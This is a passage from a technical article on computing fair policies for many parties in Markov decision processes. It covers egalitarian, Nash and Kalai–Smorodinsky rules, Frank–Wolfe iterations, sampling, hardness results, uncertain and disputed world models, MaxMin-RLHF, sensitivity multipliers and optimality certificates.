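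A lottery over thousands of policies would be awkward if each policy needed a safety proof. Planners can shorten it to at most $n$ policies with a small linear program that chooses the best probabilities for the policies already found. In the example, two rounds are enough to find X and Y, and the linear program then returns $q=0.375$ exactly. Removing the lottery altogether is much harder, because Chen and colleagues show that finding the best single solution can be NP-hard even when every weighted sum is easy to optimise.

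### Frank–Wolfe for the Nash policy

The Nash objective is a sum of logarithms, and a small change in a party's gain changes its logarithm by the change divided by the gain. Close to the current policy, the objective therefore behaves like a weighted sum of utilities in which each party's weight is one over its current gain. The Frank–Wolfe method uses this approximation again and again:

1. It starts from a lottery that gives every party a positive gain $g_i$.
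2. It calls the planner with party $i$'s reward weighted by $1/g_i$.
3. It computes the gap $G$, which is the new policy's weighted gain minus $n$. If $G$ is zero, the current lottery is the Nash policy, by the check described earlier.
4. Otherwise it moves some probability from the current lottery to the new policy, and repeats from step 2.

Zhao and Freund (2020), in *Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization*, give a rule for how much probability to move:

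$$\alpha=\min\Big\{\frac{G}{D(G+D)},\,1\Big\},\qquad D=\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\frac{u_i(\pi)-d_i-g_i}{g_i}\Big)^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy. $D$ measures how much the parties' gains differ between the new policy and the current lottery, in relative terms. A large $D$ makes the step small, which keeps every gain positive.

Starting from an even lottery between X and Y, the example converges quickly.

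| Round | $q$ | Utilities | Score of X | Score of Y | Gap | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | (5, 5, 3) | 3.600 | 2.400 | 0.600 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.591 | (5.91, 5.55, 2.45) | 3.133 | 2.808 | 0.133 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.621 | (6.21, 5.72, 2.28) | 3.008 | 2.987 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

The next value of $q$ is 0.623, which matches the exact answer to three decimals. Planners can also use the gap $G$ to decide when to stop, because the sum of logarithms is always within $G$ of its maximum. In round 3, the product of gains is within 1% of its maximum.

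The case with two policies is easy, and the general guarantee is much weaker. Zhao and Freund prove that, with $n$ parties, getting the sum of the logarithms of the gains within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum takes at most about $12n^2/\varepsilon$ rounds, plus a start-up phase that depends on how bad the first lottery is. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.05n$ brings the geometric mean of the gains within about 5% of the best and makes the first term $240n$, or 4,800 calls for 20 parties. If no party's best policy harms anyone else, the method can start from an even lottery over these policies, and the start-up phase adds at most about 2,700 calls.

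The factor $n^2$ is easy to overlook. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses Frank–Wolfe to find the Nash lottery over a list of candidate texts and says this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, without mentioning $n$. The usual theory behind that rate assumes that the gradient can't change too quickly, but the gradient of a logarithm grows without bound as a gain approaches zero. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) make a similar assumption in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, where they prove that any algorithm for single rewards can solve problems with a convex objective if the gradients are bounded. For the Nash rule, this means keeping all gains above some positive minimum throughout the computation.

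The answer has to be an average of the policies, not the last one, because the final weights can leave several policies tied, as they do with X and Y. The early policies can be rough. Zahavy and colleagues describe a version of the method in which the planner's permitted error in round $k$ is $1/k$, so it needs high accuracy only near the end. If the planner learns by trial and error, the experience this version requires grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a single reward.

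### Evaluating policies and learning rewards

Each round has two parts, which *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) calls density estimation and policy search. The planner does the policy search. Density estimation means estimating how often the current lottery visits each state and takes each action, which is hard in a large model. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) notes that this difficulty has limited most theory for concave objectives to small models. It extends the theory to large models that a limited number of features can describe. One of its conditions is that the gradient for each state-action pair depends only on how often the policy visits that pair, or on a few such frequencies. The Nash objective generally violates this condition because every party's weight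 depends on its total gain over all states.

On the other hand, the welfare rules need only the $n$ utilities, not the full occupancy measure, and planners can estimate all of the utilities from the same simulated runs. But every round still requires computing all $n$ of them. For a million parties, 11,053 rounds of multiplicative weights require computing about 11 billion utilities, and the planner also has to combine a million rewards for each state and action it considers. Both computations get smaller if the parties share a few interests, like the thousand households earlier.

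The transition probabilities may be unknown too. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard guarantees for learning algorithms don't carry over easily to welfare functions, because whether an action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy. The guarantees do apply to a single planner call, which has an ordinary reward function, but both methods choose later weights after seeing earlier results, so the data must be sufficient for every weighting at once.

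Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, shows that this takes surprisingly little extra data. For $n$ known reward functions, the number of simulator samples grows in proportion to

$$\min\{|S|,\;1+\ln n\},$$

apart from logarithmic factors in the model's size and the accuracy. Going from ten parties to a million multiplies it by about 4.5. The result covers finite models with discounting, and it counts samples rather than computation. A similar bound in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the ideal point. The data for finding a near-optimal policy for each of $n$ rewards also grows with $\ln n$, although the planner still has to run $n$ times.

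All of this assumes that the parties' reward functions are available. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) estimates each party's rewards from human feedback and then applies a welfare function. Its error bounds for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules have the same statistical rate as its bound for Nash, so a simpler rule doesn't make the rewards easier to learn. If each party compares 100 pairs of outcomes, a million parties must make 100 million comparisons, even if the utilitarian policy then takes one planner call.

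### Averages from a sample of parties

It is tempting to ask only a random sample of parties. For one fixed policy and utilities between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, says that

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

sampled parties estimate the average utility within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 parties, whether the population is ten thousand or a billion.

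Choosing a policy takes a larger sample, because some policies will look better than they are when the sample happens to include too many of their supporters, and the planner will tend to pick one of those. To keep the errors for all $N$ policies within $\varepsilon$ at once, the planner has to add $\ln N$ to the numerator. With a million candidate policies, the planner has to sample 3,501 parties. The model with five warehouses has about $10^{189}$ deterministic policies, so it requires about 88,000.

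A better calculation counts state-action pairs instead of policies, which replaces $N$ with $|S|\times|A|$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and planners multiply utilities by $1-\gamma$, a policy's utility is a weighted average of the rewards in the table. So if an estimate of the average party's reward is within 0.05 for every state and action, the resulting estimate of average utility is within 0.05 for every policy, including lotteries. The sample size falls to 2,195 for five warehouses and is only about 5,700 for twenty. The policy with the highest average utility in the sample then has a true average at most 0.1 below the best possible.

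The utilitarian rule works well with a sample of the parties, provided the parties' utilities are comparable. Sampling also saves elicitation work, since parties outside the sample never have to state their preferences.

### Rules that protect individuals

A random sample of 738 out of a million parties misses any particular party 99.9% of the time. Suppose 999,999 parties have A's utilities and one has C's. If the sample misses that one party, all four rules select X, which gives it nothing.

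| Rule | C's utility if all parties count | C's utility if the sample misses C |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 3.75 | 0 |
| Nash | 0.000006 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3 | 0 |

Sampling removes the protection that the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would have given C. The Nash rule would have given C almost no protection even without sampling, because it guarantees each party only $1/n$ of its ideal utility, which is very little when $n$ is a million.

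A sample still protects larger groups. A sample of 738 parties has a 95% chance of including at least one member of any given group that makes up 0.4% of the population, or about 4,050 parties in a million. If planners consider a million candidate policies and choose the one whose lowest utility in the sample is highest, they can be 95% confident that at most 2.3% of all parties get less than that lowest utility under the chosen policy. That is up to 23,000 parties in a million, which may be acceptable if they suffer only minor inconveniences.

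The Nash rule depends on the average logarithm of the gains, so sampling parties works only if no gain is too close to zero. If gains lie between 0.1 and 1, about 3,900 parties are enough to estimate the geometric mean for one policy within about 5%. If the minimum is 0.001, the number rises to about 35,000. Without a minimum, no sample smaller than the whole population is safe, because a single party with no gain makes the true product zero, and the sample will almost certainly miss that party. One remedy is to run, with a probability of 0.1 for example, a fallback policy that benefits everyone. Each party then keeps at least a tenth of its gain from the fallback, as long as the main policy doesn't put that party below its disagreement point.

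For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, sampling 738 parties reduces the planner calls for the ideal point from a million to 738. But the rule takes a minimum over parties, so a sample can miss badly served parties, as with the egalitarian rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules also require that nobody end up below the disagreement point, which can't be enforced for parties left out of the sample.

Planners can repair some of the damage afterwards by publishing the policy they computed for the sample and letting anyone it serves badly come forward. They then add those parties to the sample and solve again. In the example, C would object to X, and the second egalitarian policy would be $q=0.375$. This works only if parties can tell how the policy will affect them, and planners have to check the complaints because parties would gain by exaggerating them.

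### Grouping similar parties

Grouping keeps every party in the computation but treats similar ones as a single party. Grouping exact copies loses no accuracy, as long as the utilitarian and Nash rules weight each group by its size. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule benefits most, because computing its ideal point then takes one planner call per group instead of one per party.

With approximate copies, the error depends on the rule. Suppose the rewards within a group differ by at most 0.02 in every state, on the scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. Then the utilities also differ by at most 0.02 under every policy, and the worst-off party loses at most 0.04 compared with the exact egalitarian policy. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules, a 0.02 difference matters more for parties with little to gain.

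Averaging dissimilar parties is worse. If planners put A and C in one group and use their average, the group gets 5 from X and 3 from Y. B also prefers X, so all four rules choose X, even though it gives A 10 and C zero. To avoid such groups, planners have to know every party's rewards, so grouping saves computation but not elicitation. They could group people by postcode or age without asking them, but they would then treat a household that depends on electric medical equipment like any other in its group.

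### Costs compared

The table gives worst-case bounds for utilities (or fractions of possible gain) between 0 and 1. For the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the lowest value, and for Nash it is the error in the sum of logarithms. The third column is for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which for Nash is about 5% of the geometric mean. "Exact program" means the linear or convex program, which is usually the better choice if it fits in memory.

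| Rule | Planner calls, at most | Calls for 20 parties | Constraints added to the exact program | Utilities to evaluate per round | Does sampling parties work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | None | None | Yes, a few thousand are often enough |
| Egalitarian | $2\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,397 | $n$ | $n$ | No, it misses small groups |
| Nash | $12n^2/\varepsilon$ plus start-up | About 7,500 | None, but $n$ logarithms in the objective | $n$ | Only if every gain has a minimum |
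| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $n+2\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,417 | $n$ | $n$ | No, although it saves calls for the ideal point |

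## When even one policy is hard to compute

The table's figures for computation hold only if the parties care about expected utilities, accept lotteries and agree on a known world model, and if the planner finds a nearly optimal policy for every weighted sum of rewards. If one of these conditions fails, computing even a single policy can be intractable, in some cases with only two parties.

### Fairness within each run

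All the rules so far work out what each party can expect and then compare the parties. In the three-party example, the egalitarian lottery gives everyone at least 3.75 in expectation. But the draw produces either (10, 8, 0) or (0, 2, 6), so someone always ends up with nothing. If $U_i$ is the total reward that party $i$ receives in one run and $W$ is the welfare function, planners can choose between two objectives:

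$$\max_\pi\;W\big(\mathbb{E}[U_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[U_n]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[W(U_1,\dots,U_n)\big].$$

The second is the *expected welfare* of single runs. If $W$ is the minimum or the product, every lottery between X and Y has zero expected welfare.

According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026), the first objective is suitable when the trade-off over many runs matters. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the second, because a policy can count as fair under the first even if it is unfair in every run.

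The second objective can also go against what all the parties want. Suppose a policy V gives each party a utility of 1 for certain. Its expected minimum is 1, so it beats every lottery between X and Y on this objective. But if the parties care only about expected utility, all three would prefer the egalitarian lottery to V.

The conflict disappears if the system makes the same choice many times and the utilities add up across those choices. Running X on three days out of every eight and Y on the other five gives the parties (30, 34, 30) over the eight days. These totals are eight times the expected utilities of the egalitarian lottery, achieved without a random draw.

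Hall and colleagues distinguish four criteria, depending on whether the welfare function applies to each step or to the whole run, and to expected or actual losses. The table applies these criteria to the earlier example, in which two agents must do a task twice. Each time, one agent can do it alone at a loss of 10, or both can share it at a loss of 8 each. The table shows the largest loss, which for the step-by-step criteria is the sum of the largest losses in the two steps.

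| What the rule looks at | Share both times | Take turns | Coin flip each time | Coin flip decides who starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses at each step | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual losses at each step | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected losses over the run | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual losses over the run | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The first three criteria are easy to compute. For actual losses at each step, one can calculate the welfare of every state-action pair in advance and use it as an ordinary reward, so the planning algorithm needs to run only once under any rule. The two criteria based on expected losses can be solved as linear or convex programs like those described earlier. The last criterion is harder because the best action at each step depends on what the parties have already received.

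Hall and colleagues compare the criteria using the example of a transit operator that divides four spare buses between a city and a suburb each day. City demand varies, and buses sometimes need maintenance. The operator wants to maximise the benefit to whichever zone benefits less. In 1,000 simulated weeks, the criteria based on expected outcomes gave the two zones nearly equal average benefits, but left a large gap when city demand was high all week. The criterion based on actual outcomes over the whole week compensated for imbalances on earlier days and substantially reduced the gap. Equalising the actual benefits every day left both zones with less benefit over the week.

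### Keeping track of what each party has received

Planners can turn the hard criterion into an ordinary planning problem by adding each party's running total to the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and rewards each action by how much it changes the welfare of the totals, so the rewards add up to the welfare of the whole run. *AETDICE* (2026) uses the same construction and notes that it is unnecessary if the welfare function is linear. The utilitarian rule therefore still takes one planner call without running totals.

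For the other rules, the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parties. If planners round each party's total to one of ten levels, the five-warehouse model grows from 243 states to as many as 243,000 for three parties and 2.4 trillion for ten.

Maximizing expected utilities can also require memory if the parties want certain events to happen at least once. For example, 20 parties may each want the system to visit a different site. The system then has to remember which sites it has visited, and there are about a million possible combinations. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) reports that optimal policies may need memory that is exponential in the number of such goals. The earlier programs avoid this because each party's reward depends only on the current state and action.

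Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can avoid the difficulty in general, unless P = NP. Their proof uses a model in which the system hands out items one at a time, each to a single party. Suppose two parties both value five items at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Under expected utilities, the system can give everything to the winner of a coin toss, so each party expects 6 and the product is 36. Under expected welfare, the coin toss scores zero because one party always gets nothing. To reach 36, the system has to find a division that gives both parties 6, here 3 + 3 for one and 2 + 2 + 2 for the other.

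Finding the policy with the best Nash welfare is easy with five items, but with many items and parties, even approximating the best Nash welfare within some constant factor is known to be NP-hard. This is true even though nothing in the model is random. Lotteries don't help, because a lottery's expected welfare is an average over its possible outcomes, and at least one outcome is at least as good as the average.

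Fan and colleagues therefore propose a heuristic, Welfare Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning uses experience to estimate the future reward of each action in each state. Welfare Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each party. To choose an action, it adds each party's estimate to the reward that party has already received, then picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The estimates provably converge, but the policy may not be optimal.

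An example shows why the rewards already received matter. One of $n$ parties, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1. The system then chooses one party to get nothing and gives 1 to each of the others. If it remembers who got the first reward, it can leave that party out, and everyone ends up with 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right party with probability $1/n$, and otherwise the party it leaves out ends up with nothing. With 20 parties, the expected Nash welfare is 1 with memory and 0.05 without.

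Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm in two small grid worlds. In one, a taxi carries passengers on several routes, each of which represents a party. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random. They compared Welfare Q-learning with three alternatives:

- The best fixed weights, found by a grid search, gave the lowest Nash welfare in the taxi world. No set of weights led the taxi to serve every route.
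- Alternating between the parties' individual best policies worked almost as well as Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, with a switch every 227 steps. It did worse in the gathering world, where the agent ignored nearby resources that weren't its current target.
- Using the same learned estimates without memory gave lower Nash welfare.

Welfare Q-learning had the highest average Nash welfare in both worlds. Learning slowed as Fan and colleagues added parties, and they don't know whether this is avoidable.

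A policy that depends on running totals also needs them as inputs while it operates. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* identifies this practical requirement. In a simulator the rewards are available, but a deployed system has to measure how well each party is doing. If it relies on the parties' own reports, they have a reason to understate what they have received.

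A system that replans frequently can fail to deliver compensation it had planned for later. If a planner recomputes the eight-day schedule every morning without counting past days, and the schedule starts with Y, the system runs Y every day and A never gets anything. Hall and colleagues observe a similar problem in a simulation of households with batteries, where the controller carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again. The egalitarian plan gave one household no energy from the grid at first and left its compensation for later steps, so the household might never receive it.

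When Hall and colleagues reduced the capacity of a power line, the egalitarian plan spread the burden across all households. But in operation, the household with the largest load behind that line did even worse than under the utilitarian rule, and the total cost was 13% higher.

### Policies without lotteries

A lottery may also be unacceptable outside medicine. Delgrange and colleagues point out that randomisation makes a system's behaviour harder to reproduce and therefore to debug, and that a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design.

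Without lotteries, the points between two achievable utility vectors may be out of reach, so the set of options is no longer convex. Suppose the system must run X, Y or a third policy M with utilities (4, 4, 3). Both the egalitarian and the Nash rule select M, since X and Y each give someone nothing. But no planner call with a weighted sum of rewards can return M. A lottery that runs X with probability 0.4 and Y otherwise would give (4, 4.4, 3.6), which is at least as good as M for everyone. For any weights, either X or Y scores at least as high as this lottery, and the lottery scores higher than M unless all the weight is on A, in which case X scores higher than M. The planner-based algorithms would therefore never find M, however many calls they made. The utilitarian rule is unaffected, because it never needs a lottery.

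Delgrange and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic policy without memory can meet given targets, even for two parties. NP-complete means that a proposed policy is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. To illustrate the proof with the five numbers from before, suppose the system faces one of five situations, with probabilities 3/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 2/12, and must favour one of the two parties in each. To favour each party with probability 1/2, a deterministic policy has to divide the five numbers into two groups with equal sums. With hundreds of large numbers, there may be no practical way to find such a division. A randomised policy can meet the same targets by flipping a fair coin in every situation.

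The exact method is to solve a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables determine the action in each state. The program's size is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of objectives, but solving it may take exponential time. Delgrange and colleagues used such programs to approximate whole frontiers in 13 test problems, some with tens of thousands of states and often more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic policies. So the exponential worst case doesn't rule out solving large models in practice, and finding a single policy should take less work than approximating the frontier.

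Memory can partly replace lotteries, as it does in the eight-day schedule. In a two-goal example by Delgrange and colleagues, a deterministic policy without memory can reach both goals with probability 0.7. If the policy may act differently the first time it visits a particular state, it can reach one goal with certainty and the other with probability 0.8. Planners can compute such policies by adding the memory to the state, but matching a lottery's result may require an arbitrarily large memory.

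### Uncertain world models

Measurements and expert judgement usually give a range for a transition probability, not an exact number. For one party, planning for the worst case is not much harder than ordinary planning. Scheftelowitsch and colleagues describe the standard method for probabilities that lie in known intervals. The planner works through the states as usual but assumes the least favourable probabilities within the intervals at every step, and the best policy is still deterministic.

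With several parties, planners might replace each party's utility with its worst case over all the models. Suppose that in a second plausible model, X gives A only 4 instead of 10, while everything else stays the same. A's worst case is then $4q$, and the egalitarian rule selects $q=0.6$, which guarantees A and C 2.4 each. If the original model is right, A gets 6 and C still gets 2.4, instead of the 3.75 C would have received if planners had been certain about A's utility.

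The worst cases of different parties may also come from different models. A drought may be worst for one party and a flood for another, even though the two can't happen together. This doesn't affect the egalitarian rule, because the smallest of the parties' worst cases is also the smallest utility that any party gets in any model. It can affect the Nash rule, because the product of the parties' separate worst cases may be lower than the product of their utilities in any single model.

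The linear program no longer works in the same way. One policy has a different occupancy measure in each model, say $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the program has to ensure that both belong to the same policy:

$$\frac{x_1(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_1(s,a')}=\frac{x_2(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_2(s,a')}.$$

Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, so the constraint is not linear and the problem is no longer convex.

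If planners already have a list of policies, they can evaluate each one in every model and find the best egalitarian lottery with a small linear program that has one constraint for each combination of party and model. The hard part is finding good policies for the list. Each planner call now has to return a policy that does well on average over several models, even though the system isn't told which model is true. This is a *partially observable* problem, which is generally much harder than ordinary planning.

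*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) looks for policies that meet several parties' targets under every possible choice of the uncertain probabilities. It proves that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. It is unclear how much of this hardness comes from the uncertainty, because Delgrange and colleagues report that the problem is already PSPACE-hard with known probabilities if there can be any number of goals like the 20 site visits. The 2017 paper also gives an approximate method and applies it to several case studies.

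Optimizing for the worst case can make a policy too cautious, so Scheftelowitsch and colleagues trade off worst-case performance against average and best cases. Three objectives for each of 20 parties would make 60, and we would again have to map a large frontier. Even for one reward function, they offer a faster heuristic alongside their exact algorithm.

### Parties with different beliefs

The parties may also disagree about which model is right. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

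If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the robot keeps the same weights for Alice and Bob after it sees the cake, at least one of them expects no more than 20, whatever the weights.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives what an efficient policy must do instead. At every step, it maximises

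$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{observations}\mid\text{actions})\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i],$$

where $P_i$ and $\mathbb{E}_i$ are the probabilities and expectations according to party $i$'s own model, given what the system has done and seen. A party's weight therefore grows relative to the others' if its model predicted the observations better. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they shift to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. If all parties have the same beliefs, the weights don't change.

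The computation reduces to a single planning problem in which a hidden draw selects party $i$ with probability $w_i$, and that party's model and utility function then apply. An efficient policy is one that is optimal for this problem under some choice of weights. This holds for any number of parties, but the problem is partially observable because the system never sees the draw. So an ordinary planner call is no longer enough even for the utilitarian rule, which needs neither lotteries nor running totals.

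The shift in weights can become extreme. If Alice's model gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and Bob's gives it 0.4, then after 20 observations Alice's weight relative to Bob's has grown by a factor of more than 3,000. Bob agreed to this because he expected his own model to do better, and he may want to leave once he has lost. Critch and Russell mention the condition that the parties remain willing to honour the contract after the system has settled its implicit bets.

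Such bets may also not be in the parties' interest. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, less than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. Critch assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If one party has private information, the parties may do better to trade it before they choose a policy.

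Critch lists other open problems. The parties still need a bargaining rule to choose among the efficient policies. When the weights leave several policies tied, as with X and Y, Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the frontier becomes curved and the tie disappears. The parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs.

A single agreed world model, as in Dalrymple's proposal, avoids shifting weights. But a party that doesn't believe the model may still think a different policy would be better for everyone.

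### Neural-network policies

A language model can be in far too many states to list, so developers train a neural network by making repeated small changes to its parameters. Training may end at a policy that is better than all similar ones but far from the best. Convexity in the occupancy measure doesn't prevent this, because the parameters determine the action probabilities, and the objective isn't concave in those probabilities.

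The planner-based algorithms can still run with a trained network in place of the planner, but their error bounds become unreliable. In the three-party example, the best policy in the second round of multiplicative weights is Y, with a score of 4.22. If training returns X again, the best score found is 3.25, and the algorithm would report that no policy can guarantee everyone more than that, although the egalitarian lottery guarantees 3.75. If training keeps returning X, the reported limit falls towards zero.

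The Frank–Wolfe method can fail in a similar way. It starts from an even lottery between X and Y, which scores 3 under the first set of weights. If training finds nothing better, the gap is zero and the method stops at (5, 5, 3), as if this were the Nash policy. The parties can still measure what this policy gives them by running it many times, but they can't tell how much better another policy would be.

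Computing even one policy can also be too expensive. The egalitarian bound for 20 parties is 2,397 planner calls, and few developers could afford that many full training runs. They can instead adjust the parties' weights during a single run, but the bound doesn't cover this shortcut.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits one reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then trains a language model to score well on it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Its method sorts the comparisons into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains one language model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group.

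In tests with GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B, the method's win rates were on average more than 16% higher than those of ordinary RLHF. For minority groups they were more than 33% higher, with no loss for the majority. Both models are small by current standards, and the comparison doesn't show how close the trained policies came to the egalitarian optimum. The method also protects only groups, not the individuals within them.

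## What the computed point reveals about sensitivity

For models that an exact program can handle, the solver returns a single policy, along with a multiplier for each party. The multipliers show how the rule trades one party's utility against another's, and anyone can use them to check that the policy is optimal. They are much less useful for predicting how the policy would change if the parties' weights or fallback options changed.

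### Supporting weights as exchange rates

The egalitarian program for the three-party example has multipliers of (0.375, 0, 0.625) for A, B and C. Each multiplier is how much the lowest utility would rise per unit given to that party from outside the system, for instance as a payment. If C received 0.1, the system could run X slightly more often, and the lowest utility would rise by 0.0625, from 3.75 to 3.8125. The same payment to A would raise it by 0.0375. A payment to B would not raise it, because B's utility of 4.25 is already above the lowest.

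The rates hold only within a limited range. The slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* explain that a small enough change in the limits of a linear program leaves the same set of variables in the solution. In the example, the rate for C holds up to a payment of 2, when all three parties have 5. After that, B's limit binds instead of A's, and each further unit paid to C raises the lowest utility by only 0.5.

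The Nash multipliers are one over each party's gain, or about (0.161, 0.174, 0.442). Near the Nash policy, one unit for C therefore counts as much as 2.75 units for A. Chen and Hooker give the general exchange rate for α-fairness. If party $i$ gains a small unit, party $j$ can lose

$$\left(\frac{u_j}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

units without any change in total welfare. For the Nash rule, α is 1, so the rate is the ratio of A's utility to C's, 6.23 to 2.26. For the utilitarian rule, α is 0 and the rate is always one for one.

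The parties can use these rates to discuss whether a compromise is reasonable, but only if they know what a unit means to each of them. If C switches to a unit one tenth the size, C's Nash multiplier falls to 0.044, but the policy stays the same.

All of these multipliers are supporting weights, so they can't identify the policy on their own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky program gives multipliers of (0.05, 0, 0.083), which are proportional to the egalitarian ones, even though the two rules select different lotteries.

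*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy that maximises a weighted sum is certain to be Pareto-efficient if all the weights are positive. If some are zero, another policy may be better for one party and worse for none. In the earlier leximin example, the multipliers are (1, 0, 0), so the policies with utilities (2, 3, 9) and (2, 7, 9) score the same. If the achievable utility vectors form a polytope, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum with all positive weights, although the solver may not return those weights. The Nash weights would be suitable for the egalitarian policy here, since X and Y tie under those too.

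### One bound proves that the policy is optimal

Under the egalitarian weights, X and Y both have a weighted average of 3.75. A policy's lowest utility can't exceed this average, so no policy can guarantee everyone more than the egalitarian policy does.

The earlier check of the Nash policy, in which X and Y both score 3, works for a similar reason. The score adds up three ratios, each a party's utility divided by its Nash utility, so a score of 3 means the ratios average 1. Since a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, no policy has a larger product of utilities than the Nash policy. Even if planners can only show that no policy scores above 3.03, the geometric mean of the utilities is still within 1% of the best possible.

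In a large model, the checker can't score every policy, but it can verify the chosen one using a bound for a single combined reward function. Planners weight the parties' rewards, add them up and supply a table of state values that satisfies the inequality used earlier to bound a single party's best utility. The checker tests one inequality per state and action, or 1,458 for five warehouses, and evaluates the chosen policy to confirm its utilities. This doesn't require the frontier or trust in the solver. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also requires a bound for each party's ideal utility, because the weights can't reveal errors in the ideal point.

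In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) built software that produces and checks such bounds. It covers rewards collected until the process reaches a target state. Discounted rewards fit this form if the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Rounding errors often break the inequalities even when the values are nearly right, so the checker uses exact fractions. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved the checker correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

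The two best methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out above 10 million. Checking a certificate usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states. But nobody has verified the software that builds the model from its description, so a certificate may be valid for the wrong model.

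*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) applies the idea to several objectives at once. It uses Farkas' lemma, which pairs two systems of linear inequalities so that exactly one has a solution. If some policy meets all the targets, a table much like an occupancy measure proves it. If no policy does, the proof is a set of weights, one per objective, together with a table of state values. An optimality certificate combines both kinds of proof. In the example, the occupancy measure proves that every party can have 3.75, and the weights prove that they can't all have 3.76.

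The earlier algorithm by Forejt and colleagues also finds weights, but it doesn't produce the table of values that would make its answers easy to check. With linear programming, getting a certificate requires solving at most two programs instead of one. Baier and colleagues tested this on models with two to five objectives and up to 14,727 states. Solving a program took less than two seconds on average in every model, while building the model and the program took up to 72 seconds. Their prototype handles long-run average rewards and the probabilities of reaching or avoiding certain states. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to richer requirements, such as requiring the system to keep returning to a given state forever.

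The 2024 paper also shows how to find which parts of the world model a guarantee depends on. The method looks for a small set of states that is enough to prove the guarantee, even if the system gets the worst possible result whenever it leaves the set. For the largest model, a network protocol, sets containing between 0.6% and 3.9% of the states were enough for the targets tested. The parties could then focus on checking the model's assumptions about those states. Finding the smallest set requires solving a mixed-integer program, and every search for this model reached the five-minute time limit, so smaller sets may exist.

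### Optimality and safety

An optimality certificate proves an upper limit on what any policy can achieve for the parties, whereas a safety proof establishes an upper limit on the harm that the chosen policy can cause. The parties need both because an optimal policy isn't necessarily safe, or vice versa.

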